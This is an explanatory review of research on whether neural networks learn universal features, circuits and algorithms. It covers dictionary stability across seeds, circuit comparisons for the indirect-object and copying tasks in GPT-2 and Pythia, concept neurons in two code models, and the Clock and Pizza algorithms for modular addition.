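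Together, the unstable features covered much the same space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Dictionaries can cover the same space without having matching features. Suppose one dictionary has three directions in a plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can represent any point in the plane using at most two features with positive activations. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature has a match.

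Gerasimov and colleagues found the same effect in artificial data. Features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others nearly always did. The uniqueness proof by Peng and colleagues excludes such cases because it assumes that small sets of directions can't cancel out, and the three directions in each set above add up to zero. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Perhaps only some features have one correct direction.

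The share of unstable features also depends on the type of dictionary. The main GPT-2 experiments used TopK dictionaries, which keep only the $k$ most active features for each token. An older type, which penalises the sum of the activations, had only 0.3% unstable features when a similar number of features were active. But it explained 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK. Longer training reduced the share of unstable TopK features, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

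As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across seeds, but automatic methods still found plausible meanings for many features. A feature's reappearance in other dictionaries is therefore stronger evidence that the network uses it than a convincing description is.

### Separating the networks from the dictionaries

Neurons belong to the network itself, so their correlations don't depend on a second round of training. Features do, and some of the mismatch between two networks' dictionaries would appear even if the networks were identical. Wang and colleagues measured how much by repeating their Pythia comparison with smaller changes:

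| What differed from the original Pythia dictionaries | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The dictionaries' seed | 0.81 |
| The language model's seed, with new dictionaries | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Mamba), with new dictionaries | 0.74 |

Most of the drop from a possible 1 to the average of 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba occurs even without changing the language model. Retraining the dictionaries on the same Pythia model lowered the average to 0.81. Changing the language model's seed lowered it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by only 0.02 more. The effect of architecture may be slightly underestimated, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and therefore offered twice as many candidate features for each match.

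The same check works for any two networks $A$ and $B$. A researcher trains at least two dictionaries on each, with different seeds, and compares the similarity within each network, $s_{AA}$ and $s_{BB}$, with the similarity between them, $s_{AB}$:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{AA} + s_{BB}}{2} - s_{AB}.$$

Only a $\Delta$ clearly above zero is evidence that the networks differ. The dictionaries should also have the same size, type and amount of training throughout, because less training can lower the similarity score. Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries on the same Pythia model with different seeds, using only 100 million tokens, and found an average SVCCA score of 0.376 for matching layers. They found a score of 0.70 between two different Gemma models with better-trained dictionaries. Two networks that scored 0.376 with the weaker dictionaries might therefore be as similar as those dictionaries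 could show.

Peng and colleagues' comparison of two embedding models raises the same problem. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in the Gemini dictionary, fewer than a tenth, matched a feature in the dictionary of a Llama-based model with a correlation of at least 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, the number rose to 27,000. In a dictionary a quarter of the size, almost half the features failed to match even between two seeds of the same model. Peng and colleagues did not repeat this seed test at the full size, so it is unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

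## Comparing circuits in language models

Matching individual neurons or heads leaves out the connections between them. Comparing whole circuits therefore comes closer to testing algorithmic universality, provided the method of finding the circuits is reliable.

### Finding a circuit

Researchers first treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually the attention heads and the layers of neurons. Two nodes are connected if the later one can read what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) counts 11,467 of these connections in Pythia-160M.

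The best-studied example is the indirect-object task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the right answer, and researchers use the two sentences to test a connection by patching:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace what one component receives from one earlier component with the value saved from the altered sentence.
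3. Measure how much the score of "Mary" falls relative to that of "John".

A large drop means the connection carries information the model uses to predict the name. Researchers can also ablate the connection by replacing its value with zero or an average, but the choice of replacement can change which circuit they find.

Testing thousands of connections by hand is slow, so Conmy and colleagues introduced an automated method, ACDC, in 2023. It patches connections one at a time and discards those that barely affect the output. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and researchers keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.

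They then patch everything outside the circuit and check whether the model still does the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. If "Mary" leads by 4 in the full model, by 2.4 with only the circuit, and by −4 with everything patched, faithfulness is $6.4/8 = 0.8$.

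### Overlap, roles and transfer

The simplest comparison is the overlap between two sets of connections, or Jaccard index, which divides the number they share by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, the overlap is

$$\frac{60}{100 + 100 - 60} = \frac{60}{140} \approx 0.43.$$

In a graph of 10,000 connections, two random circuits of this size would share about one connection, for an overlap of 0.005.

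Random circuits are a weak baseline, however, because discovery methods may select the same highly active components for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, measured on components rather than connections. Circuits that two different methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A researcher who used different methods on two networks could therefore mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the networks.

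Measuring overlap also requires a shared list of possible connections. Networks with different numbers of heads and layers have no such list, because a connection from head 3 in layer 2 to head 5 in layer 7 of one network has no counterpart in the other. Even when two networks have the same architecture but different random seeds, the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the overlap means little until the heads are matched.

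Researchers therefore match components by role. They define a test for each role, look for heads in the second model that pass it, and check that ablating those heads has the expected effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) did this in four models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen families. It looked for heads whose activations revealed which hidden context had produced a sequence, then ablated them, with random heads as a control. In all four models, these heads helped the induction heads learn from the sequence. This method can find only roles researchers already know to look for.

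A third way to compare two circuits is to keep only one of them and test it on the other's inputs. This only works within a single model, because Pythia's connections can't be run inside Llama, but researchers can still compare the pattern of results across models. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measured how well each task's circuit worked on other tasks in five models, and used the results to group the tasks. The groupings agreed moderately across models, and agreement wasn't consistently higher between models from the same family or of similar size.

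### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia

Kevin Wang and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022. It has three main steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. Inhibition heads use this information to write a signal that makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.

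*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found all these roles in GPT-2 medium, but one of them, the negative mover head, has the opposite effect on the task there. Negative mover heads lower the score of whatever they attend to. In GPT-2 small they lower the score of the right name, which hurts performance. In GPT-2 medium the one active negative mover head attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong name, and it contributes more to the answer than any other head.

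Merullo and colleagues' better-known result is a 78% overlap between the circuits for two tasks within GPT-2 medium. One task was to identify the indirect object of a sentence, and the other was to name the colour of one of several objects listed in the prompt. The circuits shared 25 heads, while four belonged only to the indirect-object circuit and three only to the colour circuit, so the overlap was $25/32 = 0.78$.

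This figure is not directly comparable with the high overlap found by Li and Subramani, because Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads for these two tasks, whereas most of the components shared across tasks in Li and Subramani's study were layers of neurons. The circuit for an unrelated task, choosing a year later than a given one, shared only three or four of its 18 components with the other two circuits.

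An intervention also suggests that the two tasks share some components. GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues made its three inhibition heads and its negative mover head attend to the wrong colours. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuit over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens at every size. Individual heads then changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion, while other heads took over that function.

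To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured each step separately. For example, they divided the effect of patching the inhibition heads' input to the name movers by the effect of patching the input from all earlier heads. The scores stayed stable throughout training and were generally above 50%, with the final step above 70%. The larger models also scored highly, although, unlike Pythia-160M, they used duplicate-token heads.

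This is good evidence that the same broad algorithm can persist when the components change. But the scores were 50% to 70%, so the models may also use other routes, and the tests covered only steps that were already known. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same data. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

### Does the indirect-object task have a single circuit?

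Later studies found that the indirect-object circuit varies between prompts. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Nainani and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model reused the circuit's components when the prompt changed, but with additional input connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Franco and colleagues in which circuits for individual prompts fell into families in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The same name-mover head could receive quite different signals in different families.

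Rai and colleagues tested whether such differences matter. They wrote versions of the task that differed in one way, such as having three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each. They then tested each circuit on another version and counted a failure if it did clearly worse than that version's own circuit. Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they compared 21 pairs of versions:

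| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 3 |
| Only one did | 14 |
| Neither did | 4 |

When only one circuit works on the other version, its mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The four pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other version are stronger evidence of different mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found from a mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and 98% of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Averaging over varied prompts could hide different mechanisms in the same way, so two models might appear to share a circuit when they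 share only some of its parts.

Evidence from other architectures is harder to interpret. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) counted how many heads had to be ablated to remove 80% of a model's preference for the right name. The count was two to five in Pythia models and one in Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen's design, in which several heads share the same keys and values, but the two families also differ in training data.

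In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, where it can't receive a signal from inhibition heads. Ablating heads in that layer also removed almost all of these models' ability to recall facts. The head may therefore do something that many tasks need, in which case its importance is weak evidence about how Qwen finds the indirect object.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits for tasks that combine several steps differed across three architectures with about a billion parameters. It suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead of expecting a particular circuit to transfer. The study examined only one final version of each model, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from variation between training runs.

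### Many circuits with a common core

Some differences between circuits come from the discovery process. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this with a copying task in five Pythia models. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. They used ACDC to find circuits for words from four frequency bands and for a fifth set sampled by natural frequency. They used three fresh samples of prompts for each model and word set, which produced 75 circuits.

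| Model | Overlap within a frequency band | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy retained by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 13.7% |

Circuits for different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits for the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits found from words in the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. An overlap of 0.37 between two conditions is therefore little evidence of different mechanisms here, because repeating the experiment under one condition gives almost the same overlap.

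The strict core contains only the connections found in all five conditions. It performs poorly in Pythia-1.4B, but this could happen even if the circuits had much in common. Suppose a step can use either of two equivalent connections, and ACDC keeps one of them each time. If it keeps the first in three conditions and the second in two, the strict core contains neither and can't do the step. A looser core that includes every connection found in at least three conditions still contains the first. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, this looser core recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing from the strict one.

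Bayat Makou and colleagues use "one mechanism" to mean that different circuits within one model perform the same computation. Connections found for only one band of words raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The researchers also replaced the full model's activations for words from one band with those for words from another. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. The researchers did not test whether different models share a mechanism.

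As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In the six models where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are clearly separate.

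These findings are more consistent with those of Rai and colleagues than the titles suggest. In their experiments, circuits for completing a repeated sequence, a task much like copying, worked on each other's inputs in all nine pairs. Copying may have a more uniform mechanism than finding an indirect object. Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed only how common the words were, a smaller change than adding a person or rewriting the sentence.

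The way researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points. Two circuits could therefore both appear complete even if neither circuit's selected connections can do the task alone.

Researchers should repeat circuit discovery several times within each model before attributing a difference between circuits to the models, as with sparse autoencoder dictionaries trained from different seeds. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running discovery at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

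### Concepts in two code models

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared two separately trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, without matching any components. It used 58 programming concepts from Python and 57 from Rust, such as loops and imports. Its "circuits" are sets of neurons with no connections between them, so the results are more about how the models represent concepts than which steps they follow.

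For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 in which its keyword appeared only in places such as comments or variable names. If $A$ is the set of neurons active in all the real uses and $B$ is the corresponding set for the keyword alone, the concept fraction is

$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

If 200 neurons are active for every real "while" loop, and 150 of them are also active whenever the word "while" appears elsewhere, the fraction is $50/200 = 0.25$.

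The concepts with the highest fractions were largely the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. This concept-specific activity peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For six simple Python concepts, the number of active neurons spiked early in Qwen, at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12, after which the number rose steadily.

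Wilam concludes that models have dedicated circuitry for the same concepts but process those concepts in different places and in different ways. Some of the agreement may come from the prompts, because both models received the same keywords and the concept fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous a keyword is. Using the same activation threshold for both models may also explain some of the disagreement, if their activations differ in size from layer to layer.

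Wilam tested the causal role of these neurons only for Python in Qwen. Ablating them had the expected selective effect for four concepts and a marginal one for two more. For "break", ablating random neurons had a larger effect.

The study compares only two models, so it can show that agreement about concepts doesn't guarantee agreement about layers, but not how common this pattern is. Qwen and DeepSeek differ in training data, architecture and starting weights, so the comparison can't identify which of these differences caused the processing to occur in different layers. Without a pair of models that differ only in seed, it is also unclear whether a correlation of about 0.65 is high or low. Wilam proposes testing a third model. If the differences between Qwen and DeepSeek reflect two general styles of processing, a model whose concept-specific activity peaks early should also show a smooth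 rise in active neurons and use more of the same neurons for Python and Rust, as DeepSeek does.

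## Comparing algorithms for modular addition

Researchers rarely know the full algorithm behind a language model's answer, so comparing circuits gives only indirect evidence of algorithmic universality. Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can work out almost every step of the computation. The standard test is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number $p$, the modulus. Clocks work this way with $p = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

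The task is small enough to check exhaustively, since $p = 113$ gives only 12,769 pairs of inputs. Mathematicians have understood the structure of modular addition for centuries, but the network has to learn a method from only some of the pairs. It receives each number as an arbitrary token, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. Such networks often memorise the training pairs first and learn to answer the others much later, a delay known as grokking.

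### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons, and it trained on 30% of the pairs. They concluded that it worked as follows:

1. Place each input on a circle. The number $a$ becomes the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle.
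2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb.$$

3. Score every possible answer $c$ by how well its own angle matches the sum:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, each hour is 30°. The inputs 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°, which add up to 390°, or 30° past a full turn. This is the position of 1, so the answer 1 gets the highest possible score, $\cos 0° = 1$. Its neighbours 12 and 2 get $\cos 30° ≈ 0.87$, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

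With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and a wrong answer next to it would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles with different frequencies, because numbers next to each other on one circle are far apart on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

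Several tests supported this account. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in their activations. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the outputs at the five frequencies, the network's loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made the loss much higher. The results were broadly similar for other moduli and numbers of layers. Chughtai and colleagues later generalised the algorithm to other mathematical groups, such as permutations.

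Multiplication is the difficult step for a neural network. Attention can multiply because the weights that scale what a head copies can depend on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues attributed step 2 to the attention heads and neurons together.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when attention can't multiply. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. In the other they fixed every attention weight at the same value, so the attention layer could only add up what it received from the two inputs. Both networks learned the task, and both placed the numbers on circles, but the second seemed to use another method:

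1. Place each input on a circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points. By a standard identity it is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

3. Double the midpoint's angle, using absolute values instead of multiplication.
4. Score each answer as in the Clock. The result is

$$\text{score}(c) = \big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

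The inputs 2 and 3 are at 60° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 75°. Doubling this gives 150°, which is 5 o'clock. The inputs 10 and 7 also add up to 5 modulo 12, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 255°. Doubling 255° gives 510°, which is also 150° after subtracting a full turn. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

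A network can use absolute values to double an angle $t$ because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ roughly approximates $\cos 2t$. At 75°, the first expression is −0.71 and the second is −0.87. Computing an absolute value takes only two ReLU neurons, and adding more neurons improves the approximation.

### Opposite inputs

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle:

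| Inputs | Right answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of 0 for the pair (1, 7) because the midpoint is the centre of the clock. The pairs (2, 8) and (3, 9) have the same midpoint, although all three pairs have different sums.

A second frequency helps, because inputs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. With $k = 2$, each hour is 60°, so 1 and 7 fall on the same point and the extra factor is 1. But 8 and 2 also share a point on this circle, so it can't be used to distinguish them. On a 12-hour clock, adding more frequencies of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the factor for 1 and 7 is 0 at every odd frequency, and 8 and 2 share a point at every even frequency.

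The networks avoided this problem because 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. The constant-attention network mainly used frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For inputs that are 26 apart, such as 1 and 27, the extra factors are 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34. The frequency-17 circle contributes almost nothing, but the other two still favour the right answer. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network's embeddings (the vectors it had learned for the numbers) to a single circle, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

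They also found three "accompanying" circles, on which the numbers were spaced so that nearly opposite inputs came close together. These supply a score of

$$-\cos(w(a-b))\,\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which would solve the 12-hour case too. For 1 and 7 the first factor, with its minus sign, is 1, and the second is highest only at 8. With all six circles, accuracy was 100%. It is less clear how much the finished network needed the accompanying circles, because the paper gives accuracies of both 91.4% and 99.7% for the three main circles without them.

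### The same method in more detail

Descriptions of the Pizza algorithm can go further down, to what individual neurons contribute. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, describe the layer of neurons as doing numerical integration, in which each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. An identity of this kind is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}(\cos(t-\varphi))\cos 2\varphi\;d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos 2t.$$

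If the neurons' phases $\varphi$ are spread evenly around the circle, summing their weighted activations approximates the integral and so doubles the angle $t$. Two networks with 40 and 400 such neurons would use the same method with different accuracy.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the networks have no attention at all and add the two inputs directly. The analysis replaces ReLU with squaring to make the algebra exact. One neuron's contribution to the score of answer $c$ is then proportional to

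$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, so they cancel when the phases are spread evenly. What remains still has a defect, because

$$\cos^2\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c)).$$

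If the network uses every frequency equally, the scores have a peak at $a+b$ and two false peaks, half as high, at $2a$ and $2b$. For the inputs 3 and 5 modulo 23, the right answer is 8 and the false peaks are at 6 and 10.

The exact nonlinear function mattered little. After training networks with ReLU, He and colleagues replaced it with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, and accuracy stayed at 100%. With functions such as $x$ or $x^3$, whose values at $x$ and $-x$ have opposite signs, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. A definition of the Pizza algorithm that required absolute values would therefore classify networks differently even when they have the same weights and give the same answers.

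### Testing which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to tell the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, asks whether a small change to one input's embedding affects a score in the same way as the same change to the other's. The output of $x \times y$ changes at a rate of $y$ when $x$ increases and at a rate of $x$ when $y$ increases, so the two rates usually differ. Any function of $x + y$ responds equally to both. If $Q_{abc}$ is the score of answer $c$ and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings, the measure is the average cosine similarity

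$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S}\cos\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

over a sample $S$ of inputs and answers. It should be close to 1 for the Pizza and lower for the Clock.

The second measure, distance irrelevance, looks only at the score of the right answer, $L_{a,b}$. It compares how much this score varies among pairs with the same difference $d$ and how much it varies overall:

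$$q = \frac{\tfrac1p\sum_d \text{std}_a\,(L_{a,a+d})}{\text{std}_{a,b}\,(L_{a,b})}.$$

In a perfect Pizza the score depends only on the difference, so $q = 0$. A perfect Clock would always give the right answer the same score, which would make the numerator and denominator both zero. The high values found in real Clock networks come from other variation in the scores, which Zhong and colleagues suspect arises in the final step.

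| Measure | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network's outputs, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance on each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the outputs followed the Pizza formula exactly, so the 75% is not evidence that the network partly uses the Clock.

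Given this overlap, a network with exact Pizza outputs could not have reached the 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported, so their network's outputs were closer to the Clock's.

### When each algorithm appears

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues varied attention gradually. They replaced the usual matrix of attention weights $M$ with $\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J$, where $J$ is a matrix of ones, and called $\alpha$ the attention rate. By their measures, low rates mostly produced Pizzas and high rates produced Clocks. Wider networks switched from Pizzas to Clocks at a higher rate. They suggest that added width improves the layers of neurons more than it improves attention.

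Architecture alone doesn't determine which algorithm a network learns. After several attempts, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that learned the Pizza algorithm, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, but it later faded. Because the measures changed continuously with the attention rate, some networks may combine the two algorithms, using a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

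These comparisons leave out most of the trained networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy had embeddings that passed the test for circularity, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other embeddings formed lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) offers a simple explanation for these shapes. Researchers usually plot the embeddings along two of their main directions. If both directions carry waves of the same frequency, the plot is a circle. If one carries frequency 35 and the other frequency 8, the plot is a looping curve. The network may still have a complete circle for each frequency, so an unusual plot is weak evidence that the algorithm is unusual.

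### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues go on to argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into independent calculations with smaller ones. The smaller moduli must have no common factors. To find $8 + 9$ modulo 15, for example, we can work modulo 3 and modulo 5:

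- Modulo 3, the inputs are 2 and 0, and their sum is 2. The possible answers are 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14.
- Modulo 5, the inputs are 3 and 4, and their sum is 7, which leaves 2. The possible answers are 2, 7 and 12.

Only 2 is in both lists, and $17 - 15 = 2$. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by one of the smaller moduli.

A network can do the same with waves. Modulo 15, a wave of frequency 5 repeats every three numbers, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 3, and a wave of frequency 3 repeats every five, so it depends only on the remainder modulo 5. If the network adds the scores $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ from these two frequencies, the correct answer scores 2 and every other answer scores at most 1.31.

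A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller moduli to split into. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, whose members are similar instead of equivalent. For a frequency $f$ that shares no factor with the modulus, let $d$ be the number for which $fd$ leaves a remainder of 1. Numbers that are $d$ apart are then neighbours on the circle for that frequency, and an approximate coset is a run of such neighbours:

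$$\{c - k_1d,\ \ldots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \ldots,\ c+k_2d\}.$$

Modulo 59, frequency 17 gives $d = 7$, since $17 \times 7 = 119 = 2\times 59 + 1$. A wave of this frequency that peaks at 20 with value 1 is still 0.99 at 13 and 27, but −0.24 at 21. The numbers within two steps of size $d$ from 20 are 6, 13, 20, 27 and 34. For frequency 3, $d$ is 20, and the numbers are 39, 0, 20, 40 and 1. The two sets share only 20. Each frequency thus narrows down the answer, much as each remainder does in the exact theorem.

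The number of frequencies needed grows only slowly with the modulus $n$. A wrong answer can score nearly as well as the right one only if it is close to it on every circle at once, and each random new frequency makes that less likely. The chance falls exponentially with the number of frequencies $m$, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to $n$, so $m$ has to grow with the logarithm of $n$. Under an approximate model, McCracken and colleagues estimate that with

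$$m > \ln n$$

random frequencies, there is at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by about 15% of the highest possible score. This gives 4.1 for $n = 59$, 4.7 for $n = 113$ and 8.5 for $n = 5{,}000$. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies for $n = 113$. In experiments with moduli up to several thousand, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention.

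Two other findings support this account. In first layers across many training settings, McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a neuron's ReLU usually had the form

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_a) + \cos(wb + \varphi_b).$$

They call this a simple neuron. Replacing real first-layer neurons with fitted simple ones usually left accuracy at 100%. When they trained 5,000 networks on addition modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to exact cosets but also learned others.

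Networks with one layer of neurons and no trainable embeddings fit less well, because they learned all of the roughly $n/2$ possible frequencies instead of a few. Adding either embeddings or a second layer greatly reduced the number, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The waves also need not be smooth. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the input weights of ReLU networks were close to square waves, which jump between two values. Their phases still followed a simple rule: the output phase was the sum of the two input phases. This rule largely held in networks trained on heavily mislabelled data. One group of these networks had an accuracy of only 0.40%, but idealised networks built from their phases reached 95.8%, so a network can contain most of an algorithm even when its accuracy is very low.

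### Discs and tori

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared the Clock and the Pizza more directly. It examined all the first-layer neurons that share one frequency and the shape that their inputs form over all pairs of numbers.

If the neurons are simple, their phases determine the shape. When each neuron has the same phase for both inputs, two coordinates describe the whole group:

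$$(\cos wa + \cos wb,\ \sin wa + \sin wb).$$

These are the midpoints of the Pizza algorithm, doubled in length, and they fill a disc. When the two phases are independent, the group needs four coordinates:

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb).$$

This shape is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. One angle gives $a$ and the other gives $b$, so every pair has its own point. On a 12-hour disc, by contrast, the pairs $(1, 7)$ and $(2, 8)$ land on the same point.

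If attention has already added the angles, the Clock predicts a circle rather than a disc or a torus, because all pairs with the same sum would lie at one point. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of a Clock and a Pizza. In both, the points formed a disc, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. A network that added its two embeddings also produced a disc. A network that received the embeddings side by side (concatenated) produced a torus, with about 25% of the variance in each of four directions.

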